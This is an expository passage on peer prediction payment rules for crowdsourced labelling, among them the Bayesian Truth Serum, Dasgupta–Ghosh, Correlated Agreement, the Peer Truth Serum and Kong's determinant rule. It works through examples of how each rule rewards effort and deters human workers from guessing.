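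*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) introduced the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gets the missing information from the workers by asking each one to give an answer and predict what share of the crowd will give each answer. The workers must still share the same beliefs about how common the answers are and how signals arise, but the requester does not need to know those beliefs.

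The worker receives two scores. The prediction score rewards an accurate forecast of the crowd's answers. The information score rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than the crowd predicted:

information score = ln(actual share of the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose a large, honest crowd labels an objectionable photograph. About 80% say L, but their average prediction for L's share is only 43%, because they know most photographs are harmless. L therefore scores ln(0.80/0.43) = 0.62, and H scores −1.00. On a harmless photograph, H scores 0.13 and L scores −0.31.

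If Ana sees L, she thinks the photograph is equally likely to be of either kind. She expects to earn 0.15 from reporting L and −0.44 from reporting H, so she has a clear reason to report L, the rarer label. Under output agreement, she would have expected the same payment from either report.

The method needs a large crowd, and the size needed depends on beliefs the requester does not know. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, give an example with three workers, one of whom expects −0.45 from telling the truth and 0.30 from lying about the signal.

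Guessing can also be profitable under the Bayesian Truth Serum. If the information score and the prediction score have equal weight, they sum to zero across a large crowd, whatever its members do. Honest workers therefore average zero, and so do workers who all say H and predict that nearly everyone will say H. The guessers are better off because they have made no effort. Giving the prediction score less weight would favour honesty over this constant answer, because honest workers earn a positive information score on average and the guessers earn almost none.

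### The robust version

The robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Witkowski and Parkes first published in 2012, works with as few as three workers but handles only two labels. Suppose the third worker is Carl. To score Ana's answer, the requester takes Ben's prediction of how often people say H and moves it up if Ana says H or down if she says L. The prediction moves by its distance to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The requester then scores the adjusted prediction against Carl's answer using the Brier score, and adds a separate Brier score for Ana's own prediction.

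The adjustment works because Ana's signal is extra evidence about what Carl will say. If she knew what Ben had seen, her forecast would be higher than his after seeing H and lower after seeing L. She expects a better Brier score from whichever available forecast is closer to her belief, so she wants the requester to raise Ben's prediction if she saw H and lower it if she saw L.

Each Brier score is between 0 and 1, so the maximum total is 2. In the running example, honest workers average about 1.55. Suppose instead that everyone answers H and predicts that 100% of the others will say H. Ben's prediction stays at 100% whatever Ana says. Carl says H, so Ana receives the full 2 points without looking. Nobody can gain by deviating, because 2 is the maximum.

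Witkowski and Parkes suggest a modification for four or more workers. The requester sets a fixed total budget, secretly leaves one worker out at random and gives that worker whatever the others do not earn. Honest workers then earn at least as much on average as they would in any other equilibrium. But guessing still earns the same average pay for less effort, as it does with Miller and colleagues' balanced budget.

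### Why an uninformative equilibrium always exists

Waggoner and Chen prove that any payment rule with a finite number of workers and possible reports has an equilibrium in which the reports carry no information about the photographs. If the photographs were removed and the workers chose reports under the same payments, they would be playing a finite game. John Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose at random.

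The equilibrium remains when the workers can see the photographs again. If everyone else keeps choosing reports in the same way without looking, nothing Ana sees can help her predict their reports, so her best reply is the same as it was without the photographs. The proof also covers many rules with a continuous range of reports, provided the payments change smoothly enough.

Under the Brier rule above, for example, every worker could say H with probability 63% without looking. Either report would then earn Ana 0.75 on average, so she could not gain by changing hers or by looking. Honest workers average more, at 0.798. The requester cannot eliminate all such uninformative equilibria with a rule of this kind, but may be able to make them pay less than honest work.

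Waggoner and Chen also prove that a rule cannot strictly reward truth in every situation unless its payments depend on what the workers know. If Ana is the only expert, her peers may report the same thing whatever she sees, so the requester cannot use their reports to reward her for telling the truth. A rule that strictly rewards truth must therefore use some knowledge of the workers' information or assume something about it.

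### Removing or outbidding the bad equilibria

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, design payments that make constant answers unstable. They assume that the requester knows the prior and the signal probabilities, and they compare each worker with several peers. A simplified rule with three peers shows why this helps:

| Peers' reports | Ana earns if she says H | Ana earns if she says L |
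|---|---|---|
| Three H | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two H, one L | 1 | 0 |
| One H, two L | 0 | 2 |
| Three L | 0.1 | 0 |

With the usual 80% figures and honest peers, Ana again does best by answering honestly. She earns 0.41 on average, compared with 0.35 for the best constant answer. If everyone always gives the same answer, whether H or L, they all earn nothing, and any worker can gain by switching to the other answer.

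This simplified rule still rewards random guessing. If all the workers say H with probability 68% without looking, each earns about 0.45, more than honest workers do, and no one can gain by deviating. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) reports that Jurca and Faltings left the analysis of such mixed strategies open.

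Kong and colleagues show that, with two labels, Miller and colleagues' method always has between seven and nine equilibria. In an example with restaurant reviews, there are seven: honesty, the two constant answers, a biased coin toss, and three in which people randomise after only one of the two signals. Honest reviewers average about 0.52 on the version of the Brier score used there, while reviewers who always say they were satisfied average about 0.71.

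The solution has two parts. The first is a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium except the constant answers. The second is a fine on each worker whenever all the *other* workers give the same report. Ana's own report does not affect her fine, so the fine does not change how she should answer. But a crowd that always reports H pays the fine every time, so it earns less than an honest crowd.

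The crowd must be large enough that honest workers rarely all agree by chance. On a harmless photograph, four honest peers with 80% accuracy all say H 41% of the time, but 29 such peers all say H only about 0.15% of the time. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 workers are enough in one fairly difficult case, which is far more than the handful of labels many requesters buy for each item.

The method also requires that workers share a known prior, that a worker's signal makes it more likely that a peer saw the same thing, and that labels are not equally common. Kong and colleagues assume that workers get their signals without effort, so a requester who wants workers to look at the task must also scale up the payments.

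*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) drops the assumption that the requester knows the prior. Workers in its Disagreement Mechanism give an answer and a prediction, as in the Bayesian Truth Serum, and can choose from more than two labels. The mechanism pays workers individually for agreement but rewards the crowd as a whole for disagreement between people with different signals, so the crowd does not earn this reward if everyone says H.

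Honesty then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all workers use the same strategy, except those in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way. These pay the same as honesty, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that a requester who does not know the prior cannot always make them pay less. They do not help a lazy worker, who would still have to look at the task to know which label to swap. The workers must share a common prior, however, and unless the crowd is large, an equilibrium in which they use different strategies might pay more than honesty.

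Asking for predictions also makes each task longer. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that requesters will adopt such rules, because forms for reporting beliefs are cumbersome and people reason badly about probabilities. They prefer to ask only for the label and compare workers across several tasks.

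## How do payments based on several tasks treat a worker who guesses on some of them?

When each worker labels several photographs, the requester can see how often two workers' labels would match by chance. If Ana and Ben both say H on nearly everything, Ana's label on one photograph will usually match Ben's label on a different one. Such matches don't depend on what the photographs show, so the requester can leave them out of Ana and Ben's pay.

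The payment rules below do this in different ways. Here is a small set of reports to try them on:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | H | H | L | L | H | H | H | L |
| Ben | H | H | H | L | H | L | H | L |

Ana and Ben agree on six of the eight photographs, and each of them says H five times and L three times.

### Agreement beyond chance

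Under the rule Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013, Ana gets one point for a photograph if her label matches Ben's. The requester then compares Ana's label for a second photograph with Ben's label for a third, and deducts a point if they match.

On photograph 4, both say L, so Ana earns a point. If the requester then draws photograph 6 for Ana and photograph 3 for Ben, both labels are H and she loses the point. If the requester draws photograph 8 for Ben instead, she keeps it. Averaging over many draws makes her pay steadier, as Shnayder and colleagues point out, without changing its expected value. Ana's and Ben's labels match 75% of the time on the same photograph and, over all possible draws, 50% of the time on different ones. Ana's average score is therefore 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 per photograph.

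If Ana had said H every time without looking, she would have matched Ben on 62.5% of photographs. But she would also have matched his label on a different photograph 62.5% of the time, so her score would be zero. If Ben also said H every time, they would gain a point for matching on each photograph and lose it for matching across different photographs.

The general formula follows from comparing two probabilities. Let a1 be Ana's chance of saying H when the truth is H, and a0 her chance of saying H when the truth is L. Let b1 and b0 be the same chances for Ben. Then

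Pr(both say H, same photograph) = h·a1·b1 + (1 − h)·a0·b0

Pr(both say H, different photographs) = [h·a1 + (1 − h)·a0] × [h·b1 + (1 − h)·b0]

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves h(1 − h)(a1 − a0)(b1 − b0). The difference a1 − a0 is Ana's informativeness index J, and b1 − b0 is Ben's. The chance that both say L differs by the same amount, so

expected reward = 2 · J(Ana) · J(Ben) · h(1 − h)

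If the requester picks Ana's peer at random, J(Ben) becomes the average J of her peers.

Dasgupta and Ghosh include the factor of 2 in the proof of their Theorem 7 but omit it from the simpler Proposition 3. If workers are perfect (p = 1) and half of the photographs are harmless, two honest workers always match on the same photograph and match half the time on different ones, so the reward must be 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The formula gives 1/2 with the factor and 1/4 without it. The omission doesn't affect the proof that honest work is an equilibrium, but a requester who used the smaller figure to set β, the money value of a point, would pay twice as much as necessary.

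With the usual figures (80% of photographs harmless and 80% accuracy), Ana can expect these rewards per photograph:

| Ana's strategy | Her J | Peers always look | Peers look half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports truthfully | 0.6 | 0.115 | 0.058 |
| Looks at a random half, guesses the rest | 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.029 |
| Guesses every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks and reports the opposite | −0.6 | −0.115 | −0.058 |

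A worker who guesses on some tasks is paid the same whether she guesses by tossing a coin or by always saying H. In the model at the start, a worker gets 80% of her answers right whether she works honestly on every task, says H on every task, or looks at half the tasks and says H on the rest. This rule pays her 0.115 for honest work, zero for always saying H, and 0.058 for looking at half.

The factor h(1 − h) is a practical weakness. If 99% of the photographs are harmless, two honest workers average 0.007 points, about a sixteenth of what they earn when 80% are harmless. The requester must then make each point worth about sixteen times as much to give the same incentive.

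The requester must also use each of Ana's labels in deductions as often as in matches. If her label on a photograph were never used in a deduction, she could answer H on it and be paid for the easy matches.

### Why no mixture of strategies beats honest work

Dasgupta and Ghosh's Theorem 7 shows that if workers have no reason to treat one task differently from another, Ana can't do better with a mixture, such as looking at most photographs, guessing on a few and sometimes reversing her answer.

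The proof treats Ana's strategy as a mixture of the four basic ones described earlier: truth, inversion, always H and always L. For example, someone who looks at half of the photographs and tosses a fair coin for the rest puts a weight of 1/2 on truth, 1/4 on always H and 1/4 on always L. Ben's strategy breaks up in the same way. Ana's expected reward is then a weighted sum over sixteen pairings, each of which combines one of her four parts with one of his:

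- In twelve pairings, at least one of the two parts is a constant label. A constant label matches the other worker's labels equally often on the same photograph and on different ones, so these pairings earn nothing.
- When truth meets truth, or inversion meets inversion, the pairing earns R = 2(2p − 1)(2p′ − 1)h(1 − h), where p and p′ are the two workers' accuracies.
- When truth meets inversion, the pairing earns −R.

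Let t and i be the weights that Ana puts on truth and inversion, and t′ and i′ the weights that Ben puts on them. Adding everything up gives

expected reward = (t − i)(t′ − i′)R

Both brackets lie between −1 and 1, so the reward cannot exceed R. It reaches R only if both workers are always truthful or both always report the opposite of what they see. R grows with each worker's accuracy and is zero for anyone who does not look. Full effort therefore gives the highest reward, and if β is large enough, it remains Ana's best choice after she subtracts the cost of looking.

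The proof leaves one other equilibrium that pays as much as honesty, in which everyone looks at every photograph and reports the opposite of what they see. These workers match each other as often as honest workers do, and anyone who switched to the truth would match the others less often. Dasgupta and Ghosh call this equilibrium unnatural and risky. Inverting saves no effort, and it requires coordination. If a worker's peers are equally accurate and each is either honest or inverting, inverting pays more than honesty only when more than half of them invert.

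### More than two labels

Paying for plain agreement can go wrong when there are three labels. Suppose the requester splits "objectionable" into "violent" and "sexual", and honest workers sometimes confuse the two. Two honest workers might give each pair of labels with these probabilities:

| | Ben: harmless | Ben: violent | Ben: sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: harmless** | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
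| **Ana: violent** | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Ana: sexual** | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Shnayder and colleagues subtract from each entry the chance that the same two labels would occur together on different photographs. The result is the delta matrix. Each worker says "violent" 16% of the time and "sexual" 16% of the time, so chance alone would produce that pair with probability 0.0256. The actual probability is 0.03, which makes the delta slightly positive:

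| | Ben: harmless | Ben: violent | Ben: sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana: harmless** | 0.0576 | −0.0288 | −0.0288 |
| **Ana: violent** | −0.0288 | 0.0244 | 0.0044 |
| **Ana: sexual** | −0.0288 | 0.0044 | 0.0244 |

If the requester pays for exact matches beyond chance, honest workers earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.106. If both workers instead write "violent" for every objectionable photograph, they also earn the two small positive entries off the diagonal, for a total of 0.115. The payment rule therefore rewards them for dropping a distinction that the requester wanted.

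The Correlated Agreement rule, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced in 2016, removes this temptation by counting two labels as a match whenever their delta is positive. Ana's "violent" then matches Ben's "sexual" as well as his "violent". As before, the requester awards a point for a match on a shared "bonus" task and deducts a point for a match between two separate "penalty" tasks, without telling the workers which is which.

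The proof of informed truthfulness starts from Ana's expected reward, which is the sum of the deltas over all pairs of signals for which her report and Ben's count as a match. When both workers are honest, the sum includes every positive delta and no negative one, so it is as large as possible. If Ana always gives the same label, whether she matches Ben doesn't depend on her signal, so the sum consists of whole columns of the delta matrix. Each column sums to zero, so her expected reward is zero. Any other way of guessing is a mixture of constant labels, so its expected reward is also zero.

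A worker who looks at a share λ of the tasks therefore earns λ times what an honest worker would, whatever labels she guesses on the rest. When there are two labels and workers do better than chance, only pairs of identical labels have a positive delta, so the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. Ana again scores 0.25 on the eight photographs.

The requester needs to know which deltas are positive but not how large they are. Estimating the signs from the workers' own reports takes more tasks. Guessing multiplies every delta by the two workers' shares of honest work, so it leaves the signs unchanged but makes small deltas harder to distinguish from zero. The tasks must also be of one kind. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives an example where the guarantee fails because the tasks differ in kind.

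Correlated Agreement does not reward Ana for telling "violent" from "sexual", since she earns 0.115 either way. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for a delta matrix of this shape, no fixed table of points for pairs of labels can make honesty pay more than every alternative, even if the requester knows every number in the matrix. Informed truthfulness allows such ties because both strategies require the worker to look at the item.

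Overlapping labels are common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments that students on online courses gave one another on 104 questions. Plain agreement is safe if seeing one label makes every other label less likely from a peer. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more than three. On roughly half of all questions, Correlated Agreement could separate every grade from the others, except under some coordinated relabelling.

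### Paying more for a rare match

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, adjust for chance by changing the value of a match. Let R(x) be the share of all reports that are x, leaving out Ana's own. If she reports x and her peer does too, she earns

1/R(x) − 1

and if they differ, she loses one point. They call this rule the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing.

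A requester would normally take the frequencies from many workers, but this example uses only Ben's labels for the eight photographs. He labels five of them H and three L, so a match on H earns 8/5 − 1 = 0.6 points and a match on L earns 8/3 − 1 = 1.67. Ana has four matches on H, two on L and two misses, which lose one point each. Her total is 3.73 points, or 0.47 per photograph. If she had always said H, she would have earned 5 × 0.6 − 3 = 0, and always saying L would also have earned her nothing.

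An earlier version of the Peer Truth Serum assumed the label frequencies were known in advance, so workers could collude by all reporting the rarest label, which paid the most. The 2016 rule prevents this by estimating the frequencies from the workers' current reports. As more workers report a label, a match on it pays less, and if they all report it, a match pays nothing.

Honest reporting requires a "self-predicting" condition. When Ana sees x, the chance that her peer saw x must rise by a larger factor than the chance that the peer saw any other label y:

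Pr(peer sees x | Ana sees x) / Pr(peer sees x) > Pr(peer sees y | Ana sees x) / Pr(peer sees y)

The condition does not require her own label to be the peer's most likely one, and it allows other labels to become more likely too. For example, a thermometer reading of 26 degrees also makes readings of 25 and 27 more likely from a neighbouring sensor. In the three-label example, seeing a violent photograph raises the chance that a peer sees "violent" from 16% to 31%, a factor of 1.95. It raises the chance of "sexual" by a factor of only 1.17, so the condition holds.

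Ana therefore has a reason to keep the two labels separate. With frequencies estimated from many tasks, honest workers average 0.39 points, while workers who write "violent" for both average 0.26. This is consistent with Shnayder and colleagues' proof, which concerns fixed tables of points. Here, merging two labels changes the points because the merged label becomes more common. If the requester estimates the frequencies from only two tasks, the rule becomes equivalent to Dasgupta and Ghosh's and loses this advantage.

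Ana's own guessing reduces her pay in proportion, as it does under the other rules so far. The effect of her peers' guessing is more complicated. For two labels and many tasks, Radanovic and colleagues' payment formula works out to

expected reward = J(Ana) · J(average peer) · h(1 − h) / [m(1 − m)]

where m is the share of all reports that are H. Guessing lowers the average J, but it also changes m. With the usual figures, an honest Ana earns 0.265 among honest peers. If her peers look half the time and otherwise toss a coin, she earns 0.119. If they otherwise say H, she still earns 0.214, because L has become a rare label and matching on it pays more.

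This compensation can work even when peers look at only one photograph in a hundred and say H to the rest. With enough tasks to measure the frequencies, Ana would still average about 0.18 points for honest work, but nearly all of it would come from a prize of about 310 points, which she would win roughly once in 625 photographs. If the requester used only 100 photographs to measure the frequencies, the sampled reports would often include no L, and her average would drop to about 0.05.

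Radanovic and colleagues give a milder example with four possible answers, in which 10% of peers are honest and the others answer at random. A worker who has found the most common answer expects 0.08 points from reporting it. This is less than the 0.5 points expected when peers are honest, but still more than the zero expected from guessing.

### Multiplying two determinants

All the rules so far treat matching, or some version of it, as good. In *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, Kong (2019) rewards any stable relationship between two workers' labels, including consistent disagreement. The requester splits their shared tasks into two batches and, for each batch, counts how often each pair of labels occurs. With two labels, the determinant of these counts is

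(both H) × (both L) − (Ana H, Ben L) × (Ana L, Ben H)

Ana's payment is the product of the determinants from the two batches. If she has several peers, she receives the sum of these products, one for each peer.

In the first batch, photographs 1 to 4, Ana and Ben both say H on two photographs and both say L on one. On the remaining photograph, Ana says L and Ben says H. The determinant is 2 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 2. Photographs 5 to 8 also give 2, so Ana's payment is 4. If she had always said H, both counts involving her L reports would have been zero, making the determinant and her payment zero.

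The smallest version for two labels has only two photographs in each batch. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) explains that a batch then scores 0 unless each worker labels one photograph H and the other L. If both workers do this, the batch scores 1 when their labels match and −1 when their labels are reversed. A worker therefore has to tell the two photographs apart, which nobody can do reliably without looking.

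On average, the determinant from a batch is proportional to h(1 − h) · J(Ana) · J(Ben), the same quantity that appeared in Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula. The two batches contain different tasks, so their chance errors are independent, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

expected payment ∝ [h(1 − h) · J(Ana) · J(Ben)]²

Squaring the determinant of a single batch would not work, because a guesser's determinant is zero only on average and squaring would turn its random deviations from zero into positive pay.

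Because the formula is a square, it ignores the direction of the relationship. If Ana reversed all her labels, both determinants would be −2 and she would still earn 4. This makes sense for matters of taste, where one person's likes may reliably predict another's dislikes, but it is awkward when labels have right answers. A contractor who deliberately always picked the worse of two chatbot replies, one of the habits described to Cox, would earn as much as an honest one. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would give that contractor a negative score, but under this formula the requester would need some other check.

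In return, Kong's mechanism gives honest workers a stronger guarantee, called dominant truthfulness. Truthful reporting pays at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the peers do, even if most of them invert their labels. If at least one peer with informative signals is honest, truthful reporting pays strictly more than any strategy except a consistent relabelling. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest worker among peers who invert their labels would lose points.

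Guessing reduces the payment faster than under the other rules. Kong proves that when a worker garbles her signals, the determinant shrinks by a factor equal to the determinant of her strategy table. For someone who does honest work on a share λ of the tasks and guesses on the rest, that factor is λ^(n−1) with n labels, as an earlier section showed. Since the payment depends on the square, it falls to

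λ^(2(n−1))

of its full value. With two labels, a worker who looks half the time earns a quarter of full pay. With five labels, she earns only 1/256 of it.

The second row below gives Ana's average score if she decides independently for each of the eight photographs, with even odds, whether to keep her honest label or replace it with a guess. The three columns use different scales, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

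| Ana's labels | Dasgupta–Ghosh or Correlated Agreement | Peer Truth Serum | Determinant rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As she gave them | 0.25 | 0.47 | 4 |
| Half replaced by guesses | 0.125 | 0.23 | 1 |
| All H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All reversed | −0.25 | −0.47 | 4 |

If Ana has been looking at every photograph and starts to guess on 10% of them, the determinant rule cuts her reward by 19%, rather than by a proportional 10%. This strongly deters occasional guessing. But a worker who has been guessing on every photograph and starts to look at 10% of them earns only 1% of the full reward. If each look takes the same effort, the rule pushes workers towards looking at every photograph or none.

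Kong's main analysis concerns people who already have an opinion, such as restaurant customers, so it leaves out the effort of forming one. Kong notes that the guarantee needs a different definition when answering takes effort, because no payment can motivate Ana to work if nobody else does. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) sets out a wider family of such rules. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), Kong's later rules were designed partly to encourage effort better than the determinant rule does.

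### Does it matter who is guessing?

Suppose Ana, an honest worker, joins each of the two crowds from the earlier section in turn. In the part-time crowd, everyone looks half the time, while in the divided crowd, half of the workers always look and the rest never do.

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, her pay depends on the average J of her peers, which is 0.3 in both crowds, so she earns 0.058 per photograph in either. The average worker also earns the same in both, 0.029. Everyone in the part-time crowd earns that amount, while in the divided crowd half of the workers earn 0.058 and the others earn nothing. Correlated Agreement treats the two crowds alike for the same reason, if the requester uses the true signs. The Peer Truth Serum does too, if the requester takes the frequencies from the whole crowd and the guessers have the same habits in both.

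The determinant rule compares Ana with one peer at a time and squares that peer's J before adding the payments together. In the part-time crowd, every peer has a J of 0.3, so the average square is 0.09. In the divided crowd, half the peers have a J of 0.6 and the others have a J of zero, so the average square is (0.36 + 0) / 2 = 0.18. Ana therefore earns twice as much in the divided crowd.

In Kong's paper, the payment is a sum over separate peers, and each term is proportional to a squared determinant. The average of the squares of a set of numbers equals the square of the numbers' average plus their variance, so an honest worker earns more when the peers share out the effort more unevenly. The next table gives Ana's pay as a percentage of what she would earn if every peer always looked.

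| Rule | Every peer looks half the time | Half of the peers always look |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta–Ghosh, Correlated Agreement | 50% | 50% |
| Peer Truth Serum, guessers toss a coin | 45% | 45% |
| Peer Truth Serum, guessers say H | 81% | 81% |
| Determinant rule, two labels | 25% | 50% |
| Determinant rule, five labels | 0.4% | 50% |

Under the determinant rule with two labels and a work share of λ, Ana's pay falls to λ² of its full value in the part-time crowd but only to λ in the divided one. The relative gap is wider for her colleagues' own pay. When λ is 1/2, a part-time worker among part-timers earns 1/16 of full pay, while the average member of the divided crowd earns 1/4.

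These differences arise because the requester tracks which peer gave each label. If the requester instead compared Ana with a new random peer on every photograph, the counts would describe an average peer, and her pay would fall to λ² in both crowds.

Keeping peers separate also lets the requester rank workers. Kong proves that if at least three workers are informative and their errors are independent given the truth, the expected difference between two workers' payments is proportional to the difference in the quality of their reports. With two labels, Kong's measure of quality is proportional to J². A worker who reports the true answer 1% of the time and otherwise says H counts as informative but earns one ten-thousandth as much as a perfect worker. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, that worker would earn 1% as much as a perfect worker.

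All of this assumes that each worker uses the same strategy on every task. Frongillo shows that peers can defeat the determinant rule by agreeing to report a sequence such as H, L, H, L, because both batches then give a perfect score without anyone looking at the tasks.

### Rewarding agreement between rankings

Some requesters ask workers to rank items instead of labelling them, for example to order several chatbot replies by quality. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose paying a worker one point for every pair of items that a peer puts in the same order and deducting one for every pair in the opposite order. If Ana ranks three replies A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so Ana earns one point.

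A random ranking earns zero on average, since it is equally likely to agree or disagree with the peer on each pair. The expected score is linear in each worker's strategy, so a worker who ranks carefully half the time and randomly otherwise earns, on average, half as much as one who always ranks carefully. In this respect the rule behaves like Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

Simple agreement is safer here than for single labels because neither order of two replies is more common in advance. But if all workers see the replies in the same order and copy that order into their rankings, they agree on every pair without reading anything. Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the replies separately for each worker, so that copying the displayed order amounts to random guessing.

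The rule mainly adds a stronger guarantee about pay. The other rules make honesty best on average, which may not be enough for a worker who needs to reach a minimum score to be rehired. Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule, if peers are honest, an honest ranking is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. They assume that each worker is more likely to order two items correctly than incorrectly, and that workers have nothing to coordinate on except quality.

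The simulations give indirect evidence about effort, although the theory does not model workers choosing it. Chen and colleagues made one of 25 simulated workers noisier, which they interpret as lower effective effort, and measured how quickly that worker's expected pay fell relative to its random variation. As the number of items grew, pay responded more strongly under their rule than under any alternative they tested, including the determinant rule. They also took real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and scrambled one ranking at a time by swapping neighbouring items. The more swaps they made, the less that ranking earned. These results are evidence that pay would track the quality of a ranking, though nobody in either test chose how hard to work.

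## How much of the crowd must work before effort pays?

When Ana's peers guess more often, the multi-task rules pay her less for honest work. But looking at a photograph takes her the same effort whatever her peers do, so if enough of them guess, looking is no longer worth the effort.

### The break-even work share

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards agreement beyond chance, the break-even point is easy to calculate. If a share λ of her peers' answers rests on effort, their average J is λ(2p − 1). Ana then expects to score 2λ(2p − 1)²h(1 − h) per photograph by looking and zero by guessing. Each point is worth β and looking costs her c, so looking pays only if

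β · 2λ(2p − 1)²h(1 − h) ≥ c

The lowest work share at which this holds is

λ* = c / [2β(2p − 1)²h(1 − h)]

This threshold follows from Dasgupta and Ghosh's reward formula when the cost of effort is kept in the calculation, though they do not state it themselves.

Suppose a point is worth 50 cents, looking costs 3 cents' worth of effort, workers who look are right 80% of the time, and half of the photographs are harmless. If all her peers look, Ana earns 9 cents on average by looking. If only a share λ of their answers rests on effort, she earns 9λ cents, so she breaks even when λ is 1/3. The threshold depends heavily on the task:

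| Harmless photographs | Accuracy | Average pay for looking if all peers look | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 9 cents | 33% |
| 50% | 70% | 4 cents | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 5.8 cents | 52% |
| 90% | 80% | 3.2 cents | 93% |
| 95% | 80% | 1.7 cents | Looking never pays |

When 90% of the photographs are harmless, looking at them doesn't pay if more than about 7% of the answers are guesses. When more than about 91% are harmless, looking doesn't pay even if everyone else works. The requester can lower λ* by raising β, and doubling β halves λ*.

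Less accurate workers need more of their peers to work before effort pays. If Ana is right only 65% of the time while her peers are right 80% of the time when they look, 67% of them must work instead of 33%. She may therefore give up while better workers continue, which lowers the share of working peers for everyone else.

### A tipping point

In the example with 50% harmless photographs, everyone looking is an equilibrium, because each worker earns 9 cents for 3 cents' worth of effort and would earn nothing by guessing. Everyone guessing is also an equilibrium, because a worker who looks while the others guess spends 3 cents' worth of effort and earns nothing.

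There is one more equilibrium, at a work share of exactly 1/3. The extra payment from looking then exactly offsets the effort, so nobody gains by changing. Each worker might look at a random third of the photographs, or a third of the workers might look at all of them.

This mixed equilibrium is a tipping point. If the work share falls to 30%, looking earns a worker 2.7 cents but takes 3 cents' worth of effort. Workers who notice this stop looking, which lowers both the share and the earnings from looking further. If the share rises to 40%, looking earns 3.6 cents, so more workers have a reason to start.

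Universal effort and universal guessing are both stable against small disturbances. If all workers are making an effort, they will continue to do so even if a quarter of the answers briefly become guesses. If all workers are guessing, they will keep guessing unless workers start making an effort on about a third of the answers at roughly the same time, which no single worker can bring about. The same payment rule can therefore produce good labels in one crowd and worthless ones in another, depending on what the workers expect of each other.

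### Why the original theorems look more optimistic

Dasgupta and Ghosh seem to prove that partial shirking cannot last. In their Lemma 8, Ana looks at the task with some probability and otherwise reports the result of a possibly biased coin toss. If at least one of her possible peers has some skill and sometimes makes an honest effort, her expected reward rises linearly with her probability of looking, so she does best by looking every time.

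Theorem 9 applies this to the whole crowd. If any worker may serve as any other's peer, workers cannot tell the tasks apart in advance, and nobody reverses their answers, then the only equilibrium with any guessing is the one in which everyone guesses on every task.

Adding trusted workers who always report honestly removes the equilibrium in which everyone guesses, too (Theorem 10). These could be teaching assistants in a course where students grade each other, or workers with a long record of accurate answers. Ana then earns a higher reward by looking than by guessing, however small the chance that her peer is trusted. The payment rule treats all peers alike, so the requester doesn't need to know which workers are trusted.

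These theorems leave out the cost of effort because Dasgupta and Ghosh rely on a large enough multiplier β to cover it. In the proof of Theorem 10, they choose β last, after fixing the chance of meeting a trusted worker.

For any work share above zero, some β makes looking worthwhile, but once the requester has announced β, the work share can be too low for looking to pay. With β fixed at 50 cents, a mixed equilibrium exists at a work share of 1/3 despite Theorem 9, and universal guessing remains an equilibrium despite Theorem 10 if fewer than a third of peers are trusted.

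Suppose 2% of peers are trusted, with the usual 80% accuracy, and everyone else guesses. Looking then raises Ana's expected score by only 0.0036 points, so β must be about $8.33 to cover 3 cents' worth of effort. If everyone then works, each worker earns an average of $1.50 per photograph. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that no payment is negative, which would raise the average to $9.83.

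In general, β must grow in inverse proportion to the share of trusted workers. Dasgupta and Ghosh criticise plain agreement payments because the bonus for matching a trusted worker would have to grow in the same way, but so must their own β once effort has a cost. Their rule still has the advantage that the requester need not identify the trusted workers.

A requester could start with a high β and lower it once the crowd is working. With β at 50 cents, the crowd would stay honest as long as more than a third of the answers were produced with effort. At 17 cents, honest work would still be an equilibrium, but λ* would be 98%, so a few careless workers could make effort stop paying.

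Setting β also requires some idea of c and h. Dasgupta and Ghosh propose estimating the cost of effort from trials with rising rewards. They also point out that a requester can calculate a sufficient β from an upper limit on how common either label is. If that limit is 90%, the formula gives about 46 cents in the example, but this is enough only when everyone else works.

### Crowds that adjust by trial and error

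Workers may try a strategy, see what it pays and adjust, since they are unlikely to calculate equilibria. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes modelled this in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (2016). They used replicator dynamics, a tool from evolutionary biology in which a strategy gains followers in proportion to how far its pay exceeds the crowd's average.

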